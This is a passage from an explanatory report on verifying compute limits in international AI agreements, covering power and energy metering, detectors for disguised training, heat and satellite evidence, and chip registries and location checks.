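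Peak power, the highest power the site drew, limits the number of chips that ran at once, usually more tightly than the contracted capacity does. A battery can lower the peak at the grid meter for a few hours, but recharging it adds to consumption later. If the declared work varies, extra chips could also run during quiet periods without raising the peak.

Energy is power added up over time, so it limits chip-hours rather than the number of chips. The 3,000-chip site would use about 7.6 GWh in 90 days at 3.5 MW. Bringing the run to 10^25 FLOP would take another 0.6 GWh, whether the prover used 248 extra chips for all 90 days or 2,230 for ten days. In the ten-day case, the site's power would jump by 2.6 MW, or 74%. A record of power over time would make that obvious, while a quarterly electricity bill would show only an 8% increase.

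| Measure | What it limits | Rule it can support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracted capacity | Chips that could run at once | A cap on a site's size, set in advance |
| Peak power | Chips that did run at once | A cap on the size or speed of a working cluster |
| Energy used | Chip-hours over a period | A cap on training compute, if the verifier also knows how many operations each joule could pay for |

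Metering electricity does little to help enforce rules about owning chips, because a chip in storage draws no power. It also can't be used to enforce a very low threshold at a large site. The draft superintelligence treaty sets a threshold of 16 H100s, which draw only about 16 kW in training, less than half a percent of the example site's total.

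## How much undeclared computing fits within a power reading?

Even without extra hardware, the 3,000 declared H100s at the example site could pass 10^25 FLOP by running at slightly higher utilisation than the declared 40%. So the verifier needs to estimate how many operations the site's electricity could power, as well as how many chips.

### Chip-hours, operations and power patterns

If the declared work explains nearly all the computing that a cluster did, its chips had no room for a large secret job. Baker and colleagues describe three methods of compute accounting that could check this:

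| Method | Estimate of all computing | Part that the declared work explains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours | Hours for which chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × highest plausible utilisation) |
| Operations | Operations inferred from power draw and other measurements | Declared operations × the number of hardware operations allowed for each |
| Physical signatures | Hours for which chips were active | Hours in which the power draw or data traffic fits a verified job |

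Chip-hours are the easiest to measure, since the industry already bills by them. The example site uses 6.48 million in 90 days, and its declared run accounts for all of them if 40% is the best utilisation anyone could achieve. If the verifier thinks a skilled operator could reach 50%, the same run accounts for only 5.2 million. The remainder equals 600 chips running for the full 90 days, and the verifier can't tell whether the site is inefficient or hiding other work.

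This uncertainty is hard to remove. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. They suggest that the verifier could help an honest operator reach the assumed efficiency, although between rival states this would mean one giving technology to the other.

Avellar and Grunewald propose similar arithmetic for checking how customers use exported chips. Cloud companies would calculate each customer's total FLOP and report it to the US Bureau of Industry and Security twice a year. The companies would probably have to share their data, because a customer could spread its work over several of them.

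A verifier who counts operations doesn't have to guess the best possible utilisation, but chips often perform more operations than the model requires. To save memory, they may discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. A training run that repeats its whole forward pass performs about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. A verifier who allowed only six would find a third more operations than the declared work explains. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a maximum ratio of performed to required operations. Banning repeated calculations would make training considerably less efficient but would hardly affect inference, which normally has none.

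The verifier could record a declared job's physical signature by running the job on similar chips that it trusts. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might find a way to produce the same pattern in fewer chip-hours, so researchers would need to test whether this is possible. Signatures could still support the chip-hours method, because a new technique that raises utilisation may also change the pattern.

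### The energy limit and the capacity limit

A verifier can infer the number of operations from electricity use only if it knows how much energy each operation takes. This energy varies, and Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden computing could escape notice as a result. They assume that the meter's readings can be trusted, that some other method has confirmed that the declared work ran, and that the prover controls everything else.

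The energy that a chip uses over a period is:

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0

Here C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the average energy per operation of each kind, and E_0 is the overhead energy the chip would use even without computing. The meter measures only the total, E.

To avoid accusing honest operators, the verifier must accept any reading up to the most energy that the declared work could plausibly have needed. If the work actually needed less, the difference could have powered hidden operations. The most that could fit is:

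C_h ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × C_d + ΔE_0] / r_h,min

The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty about the declared work's energy, and ΔE_0 is the uncertainty about the overhead. Dividing by r_h,min, the least energy that a hidden operation could use, converts the spare energy into a number of operations.

The hidden work must also fit on the chip. Let C_max be the number of operations that the chip could perform at full speed in the number format of the declared work, such as 16-bit numbers. If the declared work uses a share h of C_max, the rest of the chip's time is free. Let γ be the speed of the hidden work's format relative to the declared one. An A100 can process 8-bit integers at twice its peak rate for 16-bit numbers, so in that case γ = 2. As shares of C_max, the two limits are:

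Energy limit = h × (r_max − r_min) / r_h,min + ΔE_0 / (r_h,min × C_max)

Capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

β = the smaller of the two

β is the largest amount of hidden computing that the meter can't exclude, as a share of the chip's declared-format capacity. As h rises, the chip does more declared work whose energy is uncertain, so the energy limit rises. The chip also has less free time, so the capacity limit falls. The worst case for the verifier is therefore where the two limits meet.

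### Measurements on A100s

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on NVIDIA A100s, an older chip than the H100, by running matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory location. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Switching the number format alone could change the energy by a factor of 13.5, and changing the data could nearly double it.

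If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range shrinks to 1.10–2.19 picojoules. The overhead was uncertain by 41.2 W. The team found a lower limit of 0.51 picojoules for the energy of a hidden operation by adding known amounts of work to a ten-second window and measuring the increase.

An A100's published peak for 16-bit numbers is 312 trillion operations per second, so with the declared work at 40% of capacity, the energy limit is:

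0.4 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 1.11

The capacity limit is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so β is 1.11. β peaks at 1.16 when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity. At that peak, the meter reading is consistent with more hidden operations than the chip could have performed in its declared format over the whole period.

That result is deliberately pessimistic. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros, which is useless computation. Kimpson and colleagues argue that a secret frontier training run would very probably use 16-bit numbers, and for hidden work in that format the worst case falls to 0.66. The formula also uses the least favourable value of every quantity at once, a combination that may not be possible on a real chip.

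An experiment on another A100 tested how much of the bound was achievable. Hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity passed the energy test, where the formula allowed up to 0.72. The worst case for a verifier who knows only the energy and the number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even if it is 0.41, the energy reading is poor evidence of compliance with a tight limit.

### What would make the bound tighter?

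Kimpson and colleagues then calculate how far β would fall if the verifier knew more. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it. The third column gives the energy limit alone, when the declared work uses the chip's full capacity.

| Condition | Worst-case β | Energy limit alone | Can a verifier rely on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The declared number format is correct | 1.16 | 2.39 | Only with a separate check of the declared work |
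| The verifier re-runs the declared work under the same operating conditions | 0.34 | 0.35 | Not yet, because nobody can reliably observe the chip's clock speed from outside |
| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as a measured transformer layer | 0.071 | 0.072 | It is an assumption about the cheater |
| The chip stayed in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 | 0.059 | It is an assumption about the period measured |

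Re-running the declared work gives the largest improvement in absolute terms, because the verifier can then measure its energy instead of allowing for the whole range. But a chip's voltage and energy per operation change with its clock speed, so the verifier also needs to know that speed. The chip could report it in a signed message, the operator could lock it, or an antenna could pick it up from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Kimpson and colleagues say none of these methods is ready to use. Without one, re-running the work leaves β at about 1, hardly better than checking the number format.

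The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's and prover's chips differ by at most 0.05 picojoules in the energy they need per operation. Four A100s of the same type differed by no more than 2–3%, but the team didn't compare different chip models. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which the team considers plausible between manufacturers, β would be about 0.54.

For the third condition, the team measured a real layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. Each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times the minimum for multiplying zeros, so the spare energy would be enough for only about a fifth as many operations. This is a reasonable estimate for one kind of useful work, but Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful work needs as much energy.

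The example site's declared run is 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP short of the limit, or about 3.3% of what its chips could do at full speed in 90 days. If the A100 results carried over to 3,000 H100s, even the tightest bound would let a site at 40% utilisation that met every condition hide about 4.8%, enough to exceed the limit. A trusted measurement of the overhead would reduce that to about 1.9%, which would not be enough to exceed it.

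However, nobody has shown that the results hold for a whole facility. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips, using the chips' own energy counters, and offer no facility-wide bound. A prover with thousands of chips can choose how to divide the declared work among them, which affects how much energy and time each chip has to spare. An external meter would also measure cooling and losses in the power equipment, adding to the uncertain overhead.

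### Undeclared chips on the same power supply

Kimpson and colleagues consider only known hardware, so the reasoning below about undeclared chips is inferred from their formula and is not one of their results. The capacity limit depends on knowing how many chips there are. If the prover has connected extra chips to the same power supply, hidden work can run on those chips as well as in the declared chips' free time, and only the energy limit remains.

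The difference is largest when the declared chips are busy. At 80% of capacity, the capacity limit allows hidden work of 0.4, while the energy limit allows about 2.0. At full capacity, a known chip has no time for hidden work, but the energy limit alone would still allow 2.39. At 40%, the energy limit is the lower of the two, so extra chips would not raise the bound.

The figures of 2.0 and 2.39 overstate the problem. Each extra A100 would draw at least 63 W when idle, plus its share of the server's power. The formula also allows a declared chip at full capacity to use 2.19 picojoules per operation, which would require 683 W, but NVIDIA rates this type of A100 at 400 W. A verifier who took these facts into account would get a smaller upper bound.

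If the verifier could meet the stricter conditions in the table, losing the capacity limit would raise the worst case only from 0.34 to 0.35 at the second step and leave it at 0.059 at the last. But the energy limit also depends on the type of hidden chip. If the extra chips used half as much energy per operation as the A100s in the experiment, the same spare energy would allow twice as many operations, and the worst case at the second step would rise from 0.35 to 0.70.

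Combining readings from the site's meter and the rack meters avoids much of this difficulty for chips outside the declared racks, but the verifier still can't tell whether the declared chips ran secret jobs.

### What kind of work did the chips do?

Some rules depend more on the kind of work than on its amount. For example, an agreement might let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. The verifier could then look for signs of training instead of counting every operation. The evidence for this approach is much stronger, at least on single machines.

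*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. These were recorded once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. A classifier built from many decision trees distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook about 3% of the other work for training.

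They then spent five rounds disguising training in new ways and improving the classifier in response. The classifier detected 43–87% of training under the hardest disguises it hadn't seen before, which were designed with knowledge of how it worked. When several GPUs trained together, it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training, which is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips. Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training is physically hard to hide, because it takes about three times as much computing per token as inference and the extra energy has to show up somewhere.

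But all of this depends on nobody tampering with the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that a chip would need to protect the readings from its operator, sign them and prove that the monitoring software is genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that on current GPUs, anyone with enough control over the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. They explore what a verifier could learn without trusting the host or the GPU, by sending the GPU puzzles, matrix multiplications and memory tests and timing its answers. A chip that is busy with other work should answer more slowly. They describe the results as indicators of use, not proof.

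### Measuring the current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this reliance on the chip's own readings by clamping a probe around an H200's power cables. They collected 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, then 680 of disguised training. They tested a classifier on each of four kinds of disguise after training it on the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a check for a brief dip in power when the model's parameters change raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a prover who used them would need more time or more chips.

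These classifiers learn what training looks like, and may miss forms of it that were absent from their data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead used an H200 to test a detector that learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else. The declared work was processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle, and the full set of recordings lasted 23.4 hours.

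The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five disguises that had not been used to develop it. Kimpson then ran the detector continuously over recordings from a separate day, on which training was hidden within declared inference 188 times. It detected every episode, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

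The results are impressive, but a real data centre would be harder to monitor. Less than 30 minutes of those 8.8 hours was text generation and the rest was idle time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is very uncertain. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 340 an hour if the verifier monitored 3,000 chips separately. Kimpson also used a single small model with 168 million parameters, whereas a commercial site might run many models and would have to declare them all. Kimpson did not test disguises that adapt to the detector.

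The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out the recordings of the idle chip, the detector raised an alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which a verifier would quickly notice. Some other faults in the recordings made it miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions and regularly test the detector with work it should flag. An alarm would be a reason to investigate but not proof of hidden training, since the detector also reacted to ordinary non-AI work that the operator hadn't declared.

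### Training rhythms at the site's meter

The site's meter, which also covers undeclared chips, might show signs of training too. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. This cycle typically repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for it in the site's total power.

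The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or networks become congested, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The team's detector divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, finds the frequencies that stand out in each, and looks for one that persists and changes only slowly. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training while wrongly flagging 1% of recordings without a main training run. The meter only has to take two or more readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

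The team also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one type seriously weakened the detector. The strongest version of that type hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the detector still caught 87% of the runs hidden this way within a day. In a small experiment, training with that version took 93% more computing to reach the same result, so hiding a large run this way could be very expensive.

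This evidence is weaker than the evidence from single chips, because Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data rather than measurements from a real data centre. Other equipment with a regular cycle could cause false alarms. Batteries that smooth out the site's power could hide the rhythm, although a second meter between the batteries and the chips would reveal it. The detector also isn't designed to detect training in which the chips don't work in step.

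At a site that declares only inference, the method might expose training on undeclared chips if they use enough of the site's power. The simulations covered training that made up as little as 20% of the load from AI work. The 250 undeclared chips at the example site would make up only about 8%, and they would probably be even harder to notice because the site declares a training run. Its meter should show a training rhythm with or without them, and the verifier would have to go back to measuring energy to find out how many chips are producing it.

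## What do heat, cooling and satellite images add?

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a data centre has to get rid of that heat continuously. The verifier can use this heat to check the electricity meter. Chips that run on a private generator or an unrecorded cable don't add to the meter reading, but they still warm the building's coolant. If more energy leaves the site as heat than enters through the meter, the site must have another supply.

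### Measuring the heat

Where water carries the heat away, the verifier needs a flow meter and two thermometers:

Q = ṁ × c × ΔT

Here Q is the heat in watts, ṁ is the flow of water in kilograms per second, and ΔT is how much the water warms as it passes through. The specific heat, c, is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, about 4,190 joules for water.

At its full rating, the site with 3,000 declared H100s gives off about 4.6 MW. If the cooling water warms by 10 °C, it must flow at about 110 kg per second. An error of half a degree in that rise changes the heat estimate by 5%, equal to the heat from 150 of the declared chips. The 248 undeclared chips that would break the limit would add about 8%, so the verifier could notice them, but might miss a group half that size. An error in the flow reading would add to the uncertainty. A larger temperature rise would help, because half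 a degree is only 2.5% of a 20-degree rise. The verifier can also put both thermometers in the same water beforehand and correct for any difference.

Where the heat is measured also matters. A chiller moves heat from the water that cools the servers to a second stream, which carries it outdoors along with heat from the chiller's own electricity use. A verifier who compared the heat in the second stream with the servers' electricity use alone would mistake the chiller's heat for heat from hidden computing.

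A more basic problem is that these instruments measure only the heat in the pipes they are attached to, so they would miss undeclared chips with their own cooling. Excess heat is good evidence of a hidden power supply, but a balanced reading is reassuring only if inspectors have also traced the pipes and vents and found no other way for heat to leave.

Some cooling systems are harder to measure than others:

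- **Evaporative cooling.** A cooling tower lets some of its water evaporate, which takes about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram. The verifier can still measure the heat in the pipe that leads to the tower. Water use offers a rough second check, since removing 4.6 MW by evaporation alone would take about 164 cubic metres a day. But towers also warm the air directly, especially in cold weather, and operators drain some water to remove minerals. An 8% difference could easily go unnoticed.
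- **Outside air.** To carry 4.6 MW with a 10-degree rise, about 380 cubic metres of air must pass through the building every second, over 3,000 times the volume of water. Its speed and temperature vary across each opening, so an accurate heat balance would be very difficult.
- **Heat storage.** Some operators cool a tank of water at night and use it during the day. A 1,000-cubic-metre tank that warms by 10 °C absorbs 11.6 MWh, the site's entire heat output for two and a half hours. That would ruin an hourly comparison. Over a week it is only 1.5% of the total, and over 90 days about 0.1%.

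### Installed cooling as a ceiling

Chips slow down or shut off when they overheat, so a site's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can sustain, whatever the source of its electricity. Inspectors can read the cooling capacity from the equipment's labels and documents.

The ceiling is usually loose because operators install spare units. Suppose four 1.15 MW chillers can handle the example site's full load and a fifth is a spare. Running all five would provide enough cooling for another 750 chips. A unit's capacity also depends on the weather and on how the operator runs it, so the number on the label isn't a strict maximum. At a site this close to a limit, knowing the installed cooling capacity would add little to the electricity readings. It would be much more useful at a warehouse that supposedly contains no AI chips, where a 4 MW cooling plant would need an explanation.

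### Estimates from outside the fence

Cooling equipment is usually outdoors, so analysts can estimate a site's capacity without the operator's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how that research group does this for its public database of AI data centres. Analysts look for three features that together distinguish such sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products gives the capacity of each unit, and the rest is simple arithmetic:

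IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE (the PUE at full capacity) of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

At a Google building in Omaha, analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. At that flow, the heat formula gives about 212 MW using the industry's standard conversion, which implies a temperature change of 10 °F (5.6 °C). The close match confirms the size of the equipment but not how much heat it was removing.

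Errors can be much larger elsewhere. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. But where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range may understate the model's error, because the team adjusted the model to fit some of the same data. The team estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

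An error of a factor of 1.4 either way would put the 3,000-chip site anywhere from about 2,100 to 4,200 chips, a range too wide to help with an 8% margin. If a site declares 1,080 chips, even a twofold error would leave the true number at about 2,160 H100s, well below the 3,248 that could break the limit.

Analysts must also recognise what they are looking at. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes it harder for others to check the results.

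Generators and substations provide partly independent estimates of a site's power. Backup generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and capacity. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak power, but many of the largest AI sites now have much less backup. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

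### Huawei's site at Horinger

This method can help locate AI chips and estimate a site's IT power without an inspection. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings on Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The buildings in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, four buildings appeared complete, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

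Satellite images showed signs of operation at three of the four buildings. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that 170 MW of IT power is in use, assuming about 76% of the rack space is occupied. This load is only about 60% of what the installed cooling could support.

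The analysts converted power into computing capacity by inferring which chips Huawei had available when each building opened. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye concluded that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

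This conclusion is fairly robust, because even at the top of the interval Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, if the estimate for Colossus 2 is right. But 3,248 H100s, enough for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP, would be 4% of the estimate for Horinger. Satellite images can therefore show which country has the bigger data centre without ruling out an undeclared cluster inside a large site.

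Thermal images may give a better idea of what is running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image of a 700 MW site, taken at a resolution of 3.5 metres, that shows where heat is escaping. SatVu, which sells such images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they can reveal when a site starts operating and which parts are active. A thermal image shows how hot surfaces are, and converting that into megawatts requires assumptions about wind, air flow and the cooling system. Thermal images are therefore probably better at showing whether a building is operating than how many chips are inside.

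### When does a site become too small to find?

If a site is undeclared, the verifier doesn't know where to point the camera. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the signs of a data centre are weaker at smaller sites. The last column below adds how long each site would take to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
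| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on such a small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 10 months |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small stands out, because only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The 100-chip site's air-conditioning units stand out less, because 43% of all commercial buildings have similar ones.

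The evidence that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to fix the boundary precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies might do better. These figures also apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

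The 10 MW boundary is too high for a limit of 10^25 FLOP. A secret site with 3,248 H100s would draw about 3.8 MW at a PUE of 1.2, so satellites might well miss it. Detection would be much more likely under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a 90-day run of that size would draw about 38 MW if all the chips were in one place. But a developer could spread the run across several small sites using low-communication training.

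More efficient chips make it harder to estimate a site's computing capacity from satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a roughly 1.6-fold annual improvement in computing per watt. At that rate, a 10 MW site built two years after another of the same power could do about 2.6 times as much computing while looking much the same from above.

Satellites can give early warning of new construction. At Horinger, buildings took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and free satellite images are frequent enough to show land being cleared. There is no such warning if someone installs chips in an existing building.

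The public record is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since the team focuses on the largest sites and acknowledges that many smaller ones could add up to significant capacity.

### Grid data, purchases and people

Electricity companies' records could help find sites that look ordinary from above. A data centre tends to draw steady power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also have steady loads. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW.

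The number of innocent candidates grows quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce at most 13 false alarms at the 10 MW threshold, but up to 300 at 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses also use around 0.1 MW, and the same test would flag 10,000 of every million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says even 5,000 H100s, which use about as much power as 5,500 American homes, are probably too few for this kind of search.

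Purchases may also point to an undeclared site. A site with 3,248 H100s would cost more than $100 million at Epoch AI's average of $38 million per megawatt of IT power. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, and that governments could look for imports far beyond what a region's declared sites need. US banks already report suspicious transactions, and in the early 2010s one report exposed an international bribery scheme. Suppliers of chillers, generators and transformers may also have useful records. This evidence would be weaker against a state that makes its own equipment and controls its own banks.

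Baker and colleagues count satellite images, suppliers' records and searches for hidden clusters only as supplements. They rate whistleblower programmes much more highly, partly because these need no new technology. If each person who knows about a secret site has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, 200 people would produce at least one report 87% of the time, but 20 people only 18% of the time. In reality the chances aren't independent, since a government could choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person, in case a government stops its employees from contacting the verifier. They also suggest paying for verified information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports.

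A small site employs fewer people who might talk, but splitting a large project across many small sites means more people know about it. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers could still expose such a project even when searches for individual buildings fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites the difficulty of finding small sites as a reason to track the chips themselves, starting at the relevant factories, of which there are fewer than 20.

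## Could records of every chip made supply the bound?

If a factory records the serial number of every accelerator it makes, an owner can no longer hide a chip just by keeping it from attesting, because the verifier can find the chip in the record and ask where it is now. Factory records could therefore supply an independent total, which attestation lacks, and the verifier could subtract the chips it has found from that total.

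Let M be the number of accelerators ever made, X the number that inspectors have seen destroyed, V the number they have verified at other sites, and W the number they have verified at the site in question. The number of undeclared chips at that site, U, satisfies:

U ≤ M − X − V − W

Suppose factories have made four million accelerators. Inspectors have seen 100,000 destroyed and have verified 3,857,000 at other sites and 3,000 at the example site. That leaves 40,000, or 1% of the total, unaccounted for. Most of them are probably broken, in storage or badly documented, but the verifier can't rule out that 250 of them are at the example site.

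The bound for one building therefore depends on records kept everywhere else. Even if inspectors made no mistakes at the example site, the bound could still be loose because a distributor on another continent lost its paperwork.

### How errors scale

To show that the site has fewer than 248 undeclared chips, the verifier would have to trace all but 247 of the four million, or all but about one in 16,000. Ordinary repairs alone could use up that margin. At the US supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, the owners of four million chips would discard 18,000 a year, and the verifier would have to count any discarded without a witness as possibly hidden.

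A 1% error is more tolerable if the aim is to prevent larger violations. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 40,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for 12 runs of 10^25 FLOP or one of 10^26, but a run of 10^27 would take about 325,000 H100s. The records could therefore rule out a secret project on that scale, even though they are useless for policing an 8% margin at one site.

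The amount of missing computing power also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If the 40,000 missing chips were TPUs of this kind, they would be equivalent to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If 1% of new chips always went missing, the missing computing power would double at the same pace, while a limit set in FLOP would not change.

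Bookkeeping can also introduce errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its public estimates of who owns AI chips because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". The mistake had inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. In a production balance, counting a million chips twice as "verified" could conceal a million undeclared ones. A registry of individual chips would catch this mistake more easily than a table of totals, since the same serial number would appear under two owners.

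### Custody from the factory onwards

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* divides the task into two steps. The verifier first locates each chip, either by monitoring the factories or through declarations and inspections, and then keeps it under observation. A production balance tracks chips rather than buildings, so it covers chips at small sites, however widely the prover has scattered them.

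A registry could work like ordinary stock accounting. Both parties would confirm each transfer, from the chipmaker to the server assembler, then to a distributor and a buyer. At every company, the number of chips received should equal the total passed on, in stock and destroyed. If the figures don't match, auditors would know which company to visit.

The records need the most care where chips are made and where they are destroyed. Some of the chips on every silicon wafer are defective, so a factory's scrap records matter as much as its sales records. Inspectors could compare the declared output with the materials used. An 80 GB H100, for example, uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. Somebody must also witness the destruction of old chips.

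Existing trade records are too inconsistent for a verifier to base a tight bound on them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

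### Shavit's proposal

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, Yonadav Shavit worked out how tracking chips could support rules on training. The proposal has three parts:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
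3. Governments monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

Inspectors then choose chips at random, retrieve the snapshots and ask the developer to account for them.

Inspecting a sample of chips works only if the inspectors know which chips the developer owns. If they choose from the 3,000 on the developer's list, they will never pick one of the 250 undeclared chips. If a registry shows that the developer owns 3,250, each pick has a 7.7% chance of being undeclared, and a sample of 40 will include at least one undeclared chip about 96% of the time. The developer must then hand over a chip with evidence of the undeclared work on it, or explain why it can't.

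If another company bought the 250 chips on the developer's behalf, the registry would list them under that company's name, and inspectors would have to ask that company for its chips too. Shavit's method therefore needs reliable records for every owner, which brings back the problem of the 40,000 missing chips.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Visiting every owner would be slow, so several proposals rely on checking chips' locations remotely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which servers around the world send challenges to a chip and time its signed replies. This is distance bounding over much longer ranges. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the challenge, the chip must be less than 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. Network detours add delay, so the verifier needs servers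 fairly close to the approved sites.

A registry makes a missing reply useful evidence, because the verifier expects a reply from the chip behind every serial number and can follow up when none comes. Many missing replies will have innocent explanations, such as a chip being in a repair shop or still in its box.

A range of 1,500 km may be enough to show that an exported chip hasn't crossed a border. It is much less useful for the balance at one site, because the verifier can subtract a chip only if the site lies outside the area where the chip could be. The verifier would learn little from this method about whether a chip was in the declared building or an undeclared one in the next town.

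Like other forms of distance bounding, the method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the method probably needs either more tamper-resistant chips or a second processor added alongside existing chips.

### Licences that run out

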